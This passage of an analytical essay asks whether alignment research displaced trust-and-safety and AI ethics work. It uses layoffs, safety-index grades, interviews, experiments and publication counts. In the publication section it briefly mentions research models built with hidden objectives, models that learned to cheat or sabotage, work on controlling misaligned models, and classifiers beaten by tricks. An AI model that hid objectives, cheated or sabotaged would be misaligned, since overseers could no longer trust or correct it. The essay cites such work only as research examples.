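Social media companies have cut trust and safety far more visibly than AI companies have. The clearest case is Twitter, now X, where the cuts had nothing to do with alignment research. The company was not building frontier models, so it had no alignment team that the savings could have gone to. Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022 and began mass layoffs about a week later, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In January 2024, Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that X had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30 per cent since the takeover, and the engineers among them by 80 per cent.

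Meta is a less clear case because it has also cut staff while spending heavily on AI. Money it saved on moderation could have gone towards data centres and models, but that isn't spending on alignment. In the September 2025 estimate of the AI safety field, only five people at Meta worked on technical safety. Their salaries can't explain the loss of a large moderation workforce. The causes Frazier and colleagues discuss, such as disputes over censorship, are much more likely.

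These cuts also show that being measurable is not enough to protect a department's work. Content moderation counts its work more carefully than most departments, tallying posts reviewed and accounts closed, and it was cut anyway. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees put their effort into what is rewarded, so a measure attracts effort only if somebody pays for the result. Executives see the number of posts reviewed as a cost. The benefits, such as prevented fraud and retained users, are about as hard to count as the catastrophes that alignment researchers hope to prevent.

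Laws can give companies an incentive to do the work by fining those that neglect it, but companies will then concentrate on whatever the regulator checks. If it is easier for regulators to inspect documents than to find out whether users are safe, the model would predict the shift to compliance paperwork that Citron and Waldman describe.

### Report cards for nine companies

If long-term research drained effort from present problems, companies that did well on one might do badly on the other. Outsiders can roughly check this with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which graded nine companies. Its "current harms" grade also covers matters outside trust and safety, such as military use, and its "existential safety" grade covers company strategy as well as research. The last column comes from Axios, which named the companies that did not answer the institute's survey.

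| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The institute converts letter grades to numbers as American universities do, so a B- is worth 2.7 points, a D+ 1.3 and an F 0. On that scale, the correlation between the two columns is 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean the grades rose together in a straight line, and a negative correlation would mean companies with better grades in one column tended to have worse grades in the other.

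This apparently strong correlation rests on very little variation, because six of the nine companies have the same grade for existential safety, an F. It mostly reflects the gap between those six and the other three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.2 points for current harms, and the other six average 0.8.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on existential safety but scored only a third of a letter grade below two of the leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on current harms. No company in the table failed on current harms while scoring close to the leaders on existential safety. xAI failed on both, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI neglected long-term research but still did not put enough resources into protecting people from Grok.

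Trust-and-safety work and alignment research can be positively correlated across companies even if they compete for resources within each one. Suppose a large company has 60 people in trust and safety and 40 in alignment research, while a small one has six and four. The large company then moves 20 people from trust and safety to alignment. Its users lose a third of the staff who protect them, but the correlation is still positive because the large company still has more of both kinds of staff than the small one. To detect the transfer, an outsider would have to track staff or spending at one company over time, but the institute's reviewers grade the quality of a company's practices instead.

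The Future of Life Institute's grading method may also make the two columns more alike. The same seven reviewers grade every subject, and each decides how much weight to give the evidence. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's openness might unintentionally grade it generously in every subject. Outsiders can't check for this because the institute publishes only the averages. Some evidence could also count twice. The institute mentions Constitutional Classifiers as a constructive attempt at existential safety, but they are filters against human misuse, so a reviewer could reasonably credit them under current harms too.

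Disclosure has a similar effect because the reviewers rely largely on what companies publish, along with their survey answers. The four companies that did not answer the survey average 0.6 points for current harms, compared with 1.8 for the five that did, and all four failed on existential safety. Not answering may have lowered their grades in both areas, or they may not have answered because they had little to report. A company can still avoid a bad grade without answering, as Alibaba Cloud did with a C-.

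A large company can afford more research and more moderators, which should raise both grades, but it also has more users and therefore more incidents for reviewers to count against it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that grades for current harms fell considerably in the previous edition, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. A company with hundreds of millions of users could double its trust and safety staff and still get a lower grade after a few terrible cases.

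The index also gives companies a new target. The institute suggests how each company could improve its score with fairly modest effort, and several of its suggestions are to publish something, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. These suggestions are sensible, but they are much easier to carry out than making a future model controllable, so a company that wants a better grade will probably follow them first.

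## AI ethics teams and the claim that existential risk displaced them

Critics who say that existential-risk research takes resources from work on present harms often have AI ethics teams in mind. Google parted with the two leaders of its best-known ethics group in 2020 and 2021, and by the end of 2023 Twitter, Microsoft and Meta had closed teams of their own. Warnings about extinction reached front pages and parliaments in 2023. The timing suggests a connection, but ethics teams had little power even before the warnings became prominent.

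### How an ethics team works

Suppose a company wants to sell software that picks job applicants for interview. Before anyone trains a model, the ethics team would ideally write an impact assessment that sets out who will use the software, who could lose a job because of it, and how a rejected applicant could object. The team may advise dropping the idea. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed ethics staff at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), and several of the staff recalled a problem that was best solved without AI.

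If the project goes ahead, the team must first choose how to measure bias. Disparate impact compares the share of each group that the software selects, while equal opportunity compares the share of each group's qualified members that it selects. In this invented example, everyone the software selects is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
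| Selected for interview | 40 | 24 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 24% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |

The software passes the equal opportunity test. But a woman's chance of selection is only 60 per cent of a man's (24 ÷ 40), and US regulators generally treat anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign. The company could reach 80 per cent by selecting ten fewer men. It would then pick 60 per cent of the qualified men and 80 per cent of the qualified women, and so fail the equal opportunity test. Someone also had to decide who was qualified, perhaps by using past managers' ratings, which may have been biased.

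Engineers who try such tools want a target. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees remembered them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Engineers can't calculate the threshold, because it depends on a judgment about which kind of unfairness matters more.

Many people who run fairness tests don't know how the measures differ, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). In one study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details, such as the name of a women's college. In another, many participants ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

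The team also keeps model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where training data came from. Without these records, another team may use a model on people it works badly for.

Much of the remaining work is persuasion. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. Another interviewee, Dave, finds out who has the most influence on a product team and makes sure that person attends when he presents his results.

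An ethics team usually has no culprit to ban, unlike the trust and safety team in Mark's case. It may not hear from the victim either, because a rejected applicant isn't the software's customer and may never learn that the software ranked her low. The team has to look for the harm on its own and then convince a colleague who wasn't looking for it.

### Responsibility without authority

It is hard to measure how often colleagues listen to ethics teams, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and drew on their fieldwork in the industry. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including four who worked on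 machine learning without an ethics role, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops.

Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Companies therefore preferred remedies that fitted their habits, such as checklists and software for measuring bias. Metcalf and colleagues worried that a completed checklist would make ethics seem permanently settled.

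Of the 26 people doing AI ethics work in Rakova and colleagues' sample, 11 volunteered time outside their job descriptions and 14 worked alone. Their employers mostly acted under pressure from the press or the law, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. Rakova and colleagues recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a project.

Ethics staff still had no power over launches. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when addressing a serious objection would mean missing the deadline. Senior managers had no reason to defend an ethics team that got in the way. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias.

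Ethics staff also had to justify their work with numbers. An intern called James worked for a company that made money from users' engagement. His team had to show that slowing the product down would save more money than it cost, and he never saw strong enough evidence that it would. He also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier staff had tried. Dave left a job because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

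These samples can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers found many interviewees through personal recommendations. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. People who feel ignored may be more willing to talk, but these agreements may prevent those with the worst experiences from doing so.

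Deng and colleagues' review is better evidence that the problem is widespread. Of the 161 studies it covers, from 2019 to August 2025, more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The studies' interviewees overlap, since most studies drew on Americans and only nine included anyone from Asia. But so many researchers probably wouldn't find the same complaint if it were rare.

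The dates matter for the displacement claim because ethics staff already lacked time, money and authority in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when Rakova and colleagues did their interviews. Their literature review mentions a fear that abstract guidelines could draw attention to future technologies instead of pressing problems. But the obstacles their interviewees described were unsuitable metrics, unclear responsibilities and managers who reacted only to bad publicity.

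### Google and Twitter

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Her supporters thought Google was suppressing criticism of a technology it planned to sell.

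Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Her supporters considered the firing retaliation. Neither side's account of the two departures involves alignment research. If Gebru's supporters are right, her research threatened a product, which fits what ethics staff elsewhere told interviewers. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Gebru's departure as a warning to people from marginalised groups who speak up.

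Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability was unusual because it published evidence of faults in Twitter's own product, including photo-cropping software that slightly favoured white faces. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led it. Elon Musk closed the team in November 2022 during the same layoffs that cut trust and safety. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day, and critics said he was discarding a rare example of corporate openness.

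Musk had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so the closure of Twitter's AI ethics team fits the critics' description of people who fear extinction and neglect everything else. But Twitter had no alignment team, so the closure, like the trust and safety cuts, is weak evidence that existential-risk work took resources from ethics work.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) relays Platformer's reporting that the company dispersed the team and later eliminated it, largely because Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers sooner. The last members lost their jobs in a round of 10,000 layoffs, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft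 kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but no longer had a team dedicated to making sure product designers followed them.

Microsoft explained the layoffs by saying that its product teams now had their own people accountable for its AI principles, according to Meyer's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023). Some of the laid-off employees thought the company had given up long-term responsibility so that it could ship products before its competitors, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023).

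Microsoft is the best case for indirect displacement. The models it was rushing to sell came from OpenAI, whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence safely. It is plausible that fear of dangerous AI helped create OpenAI, that OpenAI's models started a commercial race, and that Microsoft's ethics staff lost their jobs because of that race. But the race was the direct cause, and cutting OpenAI's alignment research would not have slowed it.

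Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team, set up in 2018, had around two dozen engineers and ethics experts. Most were to get other roles, but Meta did not guarantee everyone a job, according to Fortune (2022). Meta also closed a separate Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Startup Daily reports that this team checked such things as whether training data was diverse enough.

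In November 2023 Meta also dispersed its Responsible AI team, saying it wanted the staff closer to core product development. Most moved to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023). Many ethics staff had asked to be involved early in product development, but staff embedded in product teams usually answer to a manager who wants to launch on time.

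Shortly before breaking up its Responsible AI Team, Meta said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it continued to invest in the team, which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. The statement appeared under the heading "responsible capability scaling", a topic that concerns the risks of increasingly powerful models. Meta was therefore partly answering a question about future dangers by citing its work on present ones. Critics seldom mention that companies' public claims can substitute one for the other in this direction.

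No post or budget in these cases is known to have gone to alignment research. Companies don't publish such budgets, so a transfer could have gone unnoticed. But Microsoft's and Meta's own explanations, and the complaints of Microsoft's former staff, suggest that any transfer was to product groups.

### Ethics work in 2026

Ethics work has spread within companies even as some well-known teams have closed. Deng and colleagues find that fairness testing, which used to depend on one motivated engineer or a public scandal, has become a habit for some developers. Companies have created jobs for ethics specialists and set up committees to oversee the work. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

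Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so Microsoft still employs people who study these problems. Working there might incline them to see progress, but they also report severely understaffed teams and burnout. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes "ethical fatigue" among practitioners whose concerns always come second to delivery. Women and members of racial minorities reported a heavier strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone the product might harm.

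Generative AI has also made the technical work harder. The hiring software either selects someone or doesn't, so the team can compare selection rates between two groups. A chatbot that writes job references can give both a man and a woman a reference but describe him as "brilliant" and her as "caring", and there is no agreed list of words to count.

Other teams now do some of the work of AI ethics teams. Social bias was one of the ten faults that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers tried to fix, and ethics staff at some companies use incident reports from trust and safety in their audits. Other teams can easily take over measuring bias, but advising against building a product is harder to hand over because someone needs the standing to give that advice.

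### The case for distraction

The strongest form of the distraction argument is about the attention of politicians, journalists and funders, so it doesn't depend on alignment researchers replacing ethics researchers. People in these roles have limited time, and human extinction is more exciting than a biased ranking of job applicants. Companies benefit because warning about a hypothetical threat makes their products sound powerful and, as an article in The Wire Science points out, requires far less sacrifice than repairing the damage those products already do.

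Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that company research reports steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and they called the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden that summer "toothless". A *Nature* editorial the same year told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, and adds that people in poorer countries suffer from AI now while richer countries worry about the future.

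In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further. They traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argued that the people who fear AGI and the people who want to build it share much of the same outlook. Apart from this history, they argued that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can specify all the tests for a system meant to do everything. They therefore want companies to build narrower systems. Many alignment researchers would agree that general systems are hard to test, and some of them work for companies that are building one.

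*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step needs evidence, and a simpler explanation for the first is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. The paper also notes that companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

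This weakens the claim about hype more than the claim about regulators, since a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. But legislators have not dropped present harms since 2023. California passed rules for companion chatbots as well as a law on catastrophic risks, and the states suing OpenAI lead with harm to teenagers. Bias in hiring is less prominent in those laws and lawsuits, but if anything has pushed it aside, it may be other present harms.

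### The opposite complaint

Some people think that attention to present harms leads to neglect of existential risk, and that this neglect is the more dangerous kind. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the *Nature* editorial using a basic principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be eight million. This calculation is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but a company can't use it to decide how much to spend, because nobody knows the true probability or how much another million dollars would reduce it.

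A forum post titled *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists the argument that laws already cover current harms but few cover threats of extinction. That was a fair point in 2023, but California, New York and the EU have since passed laws that cover catastrophic risks from AI, although none requires a company to prove that its model can't escape human control.

The claim that present-day work took resources from long-term research also needs evidence. In the known complaints about Superalignment's missing computing power, no one blamed ethics staff. Ethics teams and long-term alignment teams have both lost out to product development, and each would probably gain more from some power to delay a launch than from the other's budget.

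Experts don't divide neatly into the two camps either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
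| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Most of these risks involve both present and future harms. Disinformation harms people now and could make it harder for governments to cooperate in a crisis. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Some remedies also address both kinds of harm. An article in TIME recommends independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that evades human control.

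### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

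Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also lower ratings of present harms.

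| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

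A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would otherwise look true by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the February increase is statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction argument.

Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the argument. It narrowly missed the standard and did not recur in June. The June result implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Even averaging the two experiments gives a fall of only about 0.16. People in all the groups still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

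The experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines. They can't show how years of such headlines would affect people's views, or which articles newspapers leave out to make room for them. The results support little more than Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

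In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) looked at behaviour outside the laboratory, using new policies, web searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, and funding for organisations that work on current harms. He found some reason to think that concern about existential risk had not reduced any of these. He also pointed out that limited attention doesn't prove a trade-off, because concern about extinction could take attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms.

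Grunewald wrote for a forum of effective altruists, who had reason to welcome his conclusion, and he had only about a year of data. ChatGPT arrived at the start of that year and increased interest in everything about AI. So attention to present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. His evidence counts against a large distraction but can't rule out a small one.

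Campaigners may have their own reason to discuss extinction risk and present harms together. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, while people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their advice would lead people who fear extinction to talk more about present harms. Some of the researchers work for an advocacy foundation that wants to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the findings.

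### From public opinion to a company's budget

Public opinion affects ethics teams because outside pressure is a large part of why companies created them. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction headlines haven't made people stop caring about biased software, and that ethics staff can still cite public concern, which is one of their few arguments.

But a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, so the ratings don't show which one a manager with a single vacancy would choose to address. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in their first two experiments, but based their test of distraction on the ratings. Even rankings would describe only the public's priorities, not those of the executives who closed the ethics teams and had launch dates and investors to consider. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments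 do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Companies also respond to particular scandals more than to average opinion. Ethics staff won support by asking what a journalist might find, and Deng and colleagues report that customers' demands and the prospect of regulation also persuade managers. An ethics team can cite any of these in a meeting, but in the companies Ali and colleagues studied, the product manager still decided whether there was time to act.

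## What companies and universities publish

Several groups of researchers have counted what AI companies publish. A research paper takes months of work, so the counts give a rough idea of priorities to outsiders, who can't see the meetings in which product managers overrule ethics teams or the budgets behind those decisions. The counts cover alignment research and AI ethics much better than trust and safety, whose staff seldom write papers.

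### Safety papers from the leading companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. Of these papers, 39 per cent were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24 per cent were about translating models' weights into concepts that people can understand, and 11 per cent were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one paper was about model organisms, and none was about controlling models that might be misaligned.

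Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company stood to gain from each subject in reputation, regulatory compliance, and usefulness to customers. Companies benefit from training on human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. The study found little reason for companies to become much more interested in model organisms. That forecast held up poorly, since Anthropic soon built a model with a hidden objective, then one that learned to cheat, and then three that engaged in sabotage.

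In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included research on systems already in use, which Delaney and colleagues had left out. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort these into eight categories by title and abstract. For most of the results, a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

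By this count, safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly of models not yet on sale. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words connected with high-risk uses and with harms after release, and found them in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

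| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share that were also safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

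The last column shows why the 4 and 6 per cent are hard to interpret. About three-quarters of the medical papers were not about safety. A paper on a model that writes up a clinician's notes would count because it contains the word "clinician". The search had no terms for suicide, harassment or child abuse, which take up much of a trust and safety team's time, but it did include "sycophancy" and "reward hacking", which alignment researchers study. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which is a better sign of neglect.

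Microsoft researchers helped write Deng and colleagues' review of ethics practice, so Strauss and colleagues overstate when they write that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias.

Their comparison of influence has a different weakness, because a few famous papers can dominate average citation counts. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, but the dataset lacks the citations of one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. OpenAI's other papers in the dataset had fewer than 18,000 combined.

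### Commerce and fear of extinction as explanations

Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and on "'x-risk' ideology", meaning the belief that the main danger is a powerful model acting on its own. They note that alignment and evaluation research both have roots in that belief. They also describe how OpenAI published on the effects of its released models before it turned to existential risks and profitable products.

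Commercial interest and fear of extinction would each lead companies to publish many alignment papers, so the total doesn't show which is responsible. Subjects that matter to customers but have little to do with extinction, or the reverse, are more useful evidence. Hallucination is bad for business, and accuracy was the subject of 1.6 per cent of company papers, compared with 0.8 per cent of university papers. Control of misaligned models matters a great deal to people who fear extinction but did little for sales in 2024, and Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it. The counts are small, but they fit a commercial motive better than fear of extinction.

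Neither explanation easily accounts for the universities' figure. Universities don't sell chatbots, and most of their researchers don't work on existential risk, yet their share of papers on these subjects was only two percentage points higher than the companies'. Strauss and colleagues give a likely reason, which is that outside researchers can't get the conversation logs they would need. Strauss's group wants companies to provide such data, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but outside researchers do lack access.

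A fairer test of the two explanations would compare companies with different histories. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Microsoft and Meta were founded for other reasons. If all five companies neglected post-release harms equally, commerce would be the simpler explanation. However, the dataset has only about 60 papers each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so only a large difference would show up.

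### Company websites in January 2026

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is a more recent count of what the three companies chose to put on their websites, up to the end of 2025. It covers all the publications the author found, on safety or any other topic, including 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic.

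The author warns that the companies' figures are not comparable, because DeepMind lists its papers in an index while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to feature on a blog, and OpenAI seems to be more selective. The count gives a short post the same weight as two years of research. Anthropic's decline might only mean that the staff who build its products now post more.

The data can't support the author's conclusion that Anthropic owes its reputation for safety mostly to what it did around 2023. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results on a separate website, which the count appears to have missed. Titles can also mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was largely about the danger of a model's hacking skills, which readers couldn't guess from the title.

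Secrecy distorts the share of a company's papers that are about safety. Companies rarely publish the methods that make their best models more capable, since competitors would copy them, but they can publish much of their safety research with little harm to their business. If 16 per cent of a company's papers are about safety, its researchers probably spend less than 16 per cent of their time on it.

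### Why trust and safety staff publish little

If OpenAI's investigators wrote a paper on how stalkers use chatbots, based on cases like Mark's, they could remove his name, but the conversations would still contain details that could identify his former girlfriend. If they cut all of those details, other researchers couldn't check their conclusions.

The company's lawyers would also object, because a finding that the chatbot had often helped stalkers would be useful to any victim who sued, as well as to other companies' safety teams. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy an "economically rational response" to competition and the risk of lawsuits, because detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation.

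One proposed remedy is to copy the rules for banks. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the law protects them from civil claims over reports made in good faith. AI companies could get similar protection for sharing records of high-risk uses. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. This would address the lawyers' objection, though users might still object to strangers reading their conversations.

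If companies published which phrases set off an alarm, abusers could learn to avoid them. Delaney and colleagues accept this as a good reason to keep some safety research private, and add that publication could also help competitors or foreign governments. They consider interpretability fairly harmless to publish, which is one reason it takes up more of the literature than abuse detection does.

Companies could still publish more than they do. Anthropic described how its Constitutional Classifiers work, how often they block harmless requests, and which tricks have beaten them, and the classifiers remained useful. A trust and safety team could similarly publish how many stalking cases its system misses in tests, without listing the phrases the system looks for.

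These teams do publish some of what they learn, but in forms that the counts exclude. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports describe real criminals and spies in more detail than most academic work can. Anthropic's study of banned accounts and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress drew on data that no university has. A count of conference papers would leave out all of these, as well as OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra and everything in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*.

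Leaving system cards out of the counts hides both alignment work and work on misuse. The counts also leave out threat reports, which are almost entirely the work of people who investigate abuse, so they probably make trust and safety look smaller than it is. Nobody can correct the counts for this, because one threat report might represent a week's work or a large team's whole year.

### Growth of safety and ethics at conferences

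AI ethics researchers publish papers, so conference proceedings are a better guide to whether their field has shrunk. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three cover ethics and society.

| | Papers in 2020 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
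|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 0.5% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| AI ethics | 318 | 4.6% | 1,213 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 6,594 | 94.9% | 17,665 | 87.6% |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers also almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose a little. The share of papers on other topics, mostly ordinary machine learning, shrank. Ethics papers also became less concentrated in the three ethics conferences, which published 40 per cent of them in 2020–2022 and 32 per cent in 2023–2025.

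The study describes safety as "overshadowing" ethics. That may be true in politics and the press, but these figures don't show that ethics is in decline. They also don't rule out that safety harmed ethics, which might have grown faster if safety had stayed small.

Much of the growth in safety research was in subjects other than catastrophes. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. That figure understates their share of safety research, because people who work on those subjects often publish on websites or as preprints, which the study excluded. Interpretability would have been more likely than research on extinction to crowd out ethics at these conferences, if anything had.

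The study used language models to classify papers by title and abstract. When a second model disagreed, one of the authors decided which label was right, choosing the original in 73 per cent of cases. Misclassification could change the totals for 2025, when the two fields were close, but it could hardly account for a 38-fold increase in safety papers.

Silva was mainly interested in harm to Black people. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. This is partly because the study normally classified social bias in language models as ethics. But the study recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its category, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety.

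Several of those papers found that filters for toxic language and hate speech harm speakers of African American English. Trust and safety teams use such filters. Because ethics researchers found the fault, the staff who maintain the filters may never hear of it if they read only safety papers.

Silva also collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. The figures therefore predate that year's pauses in training and lawsuits, either of which could change what researchers study.

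### Who writes with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own field, so each group can miss what the other has found. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They used keywords to assign each author to a safety, ethics or mixed group. They counted co-authorship as collaboration and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

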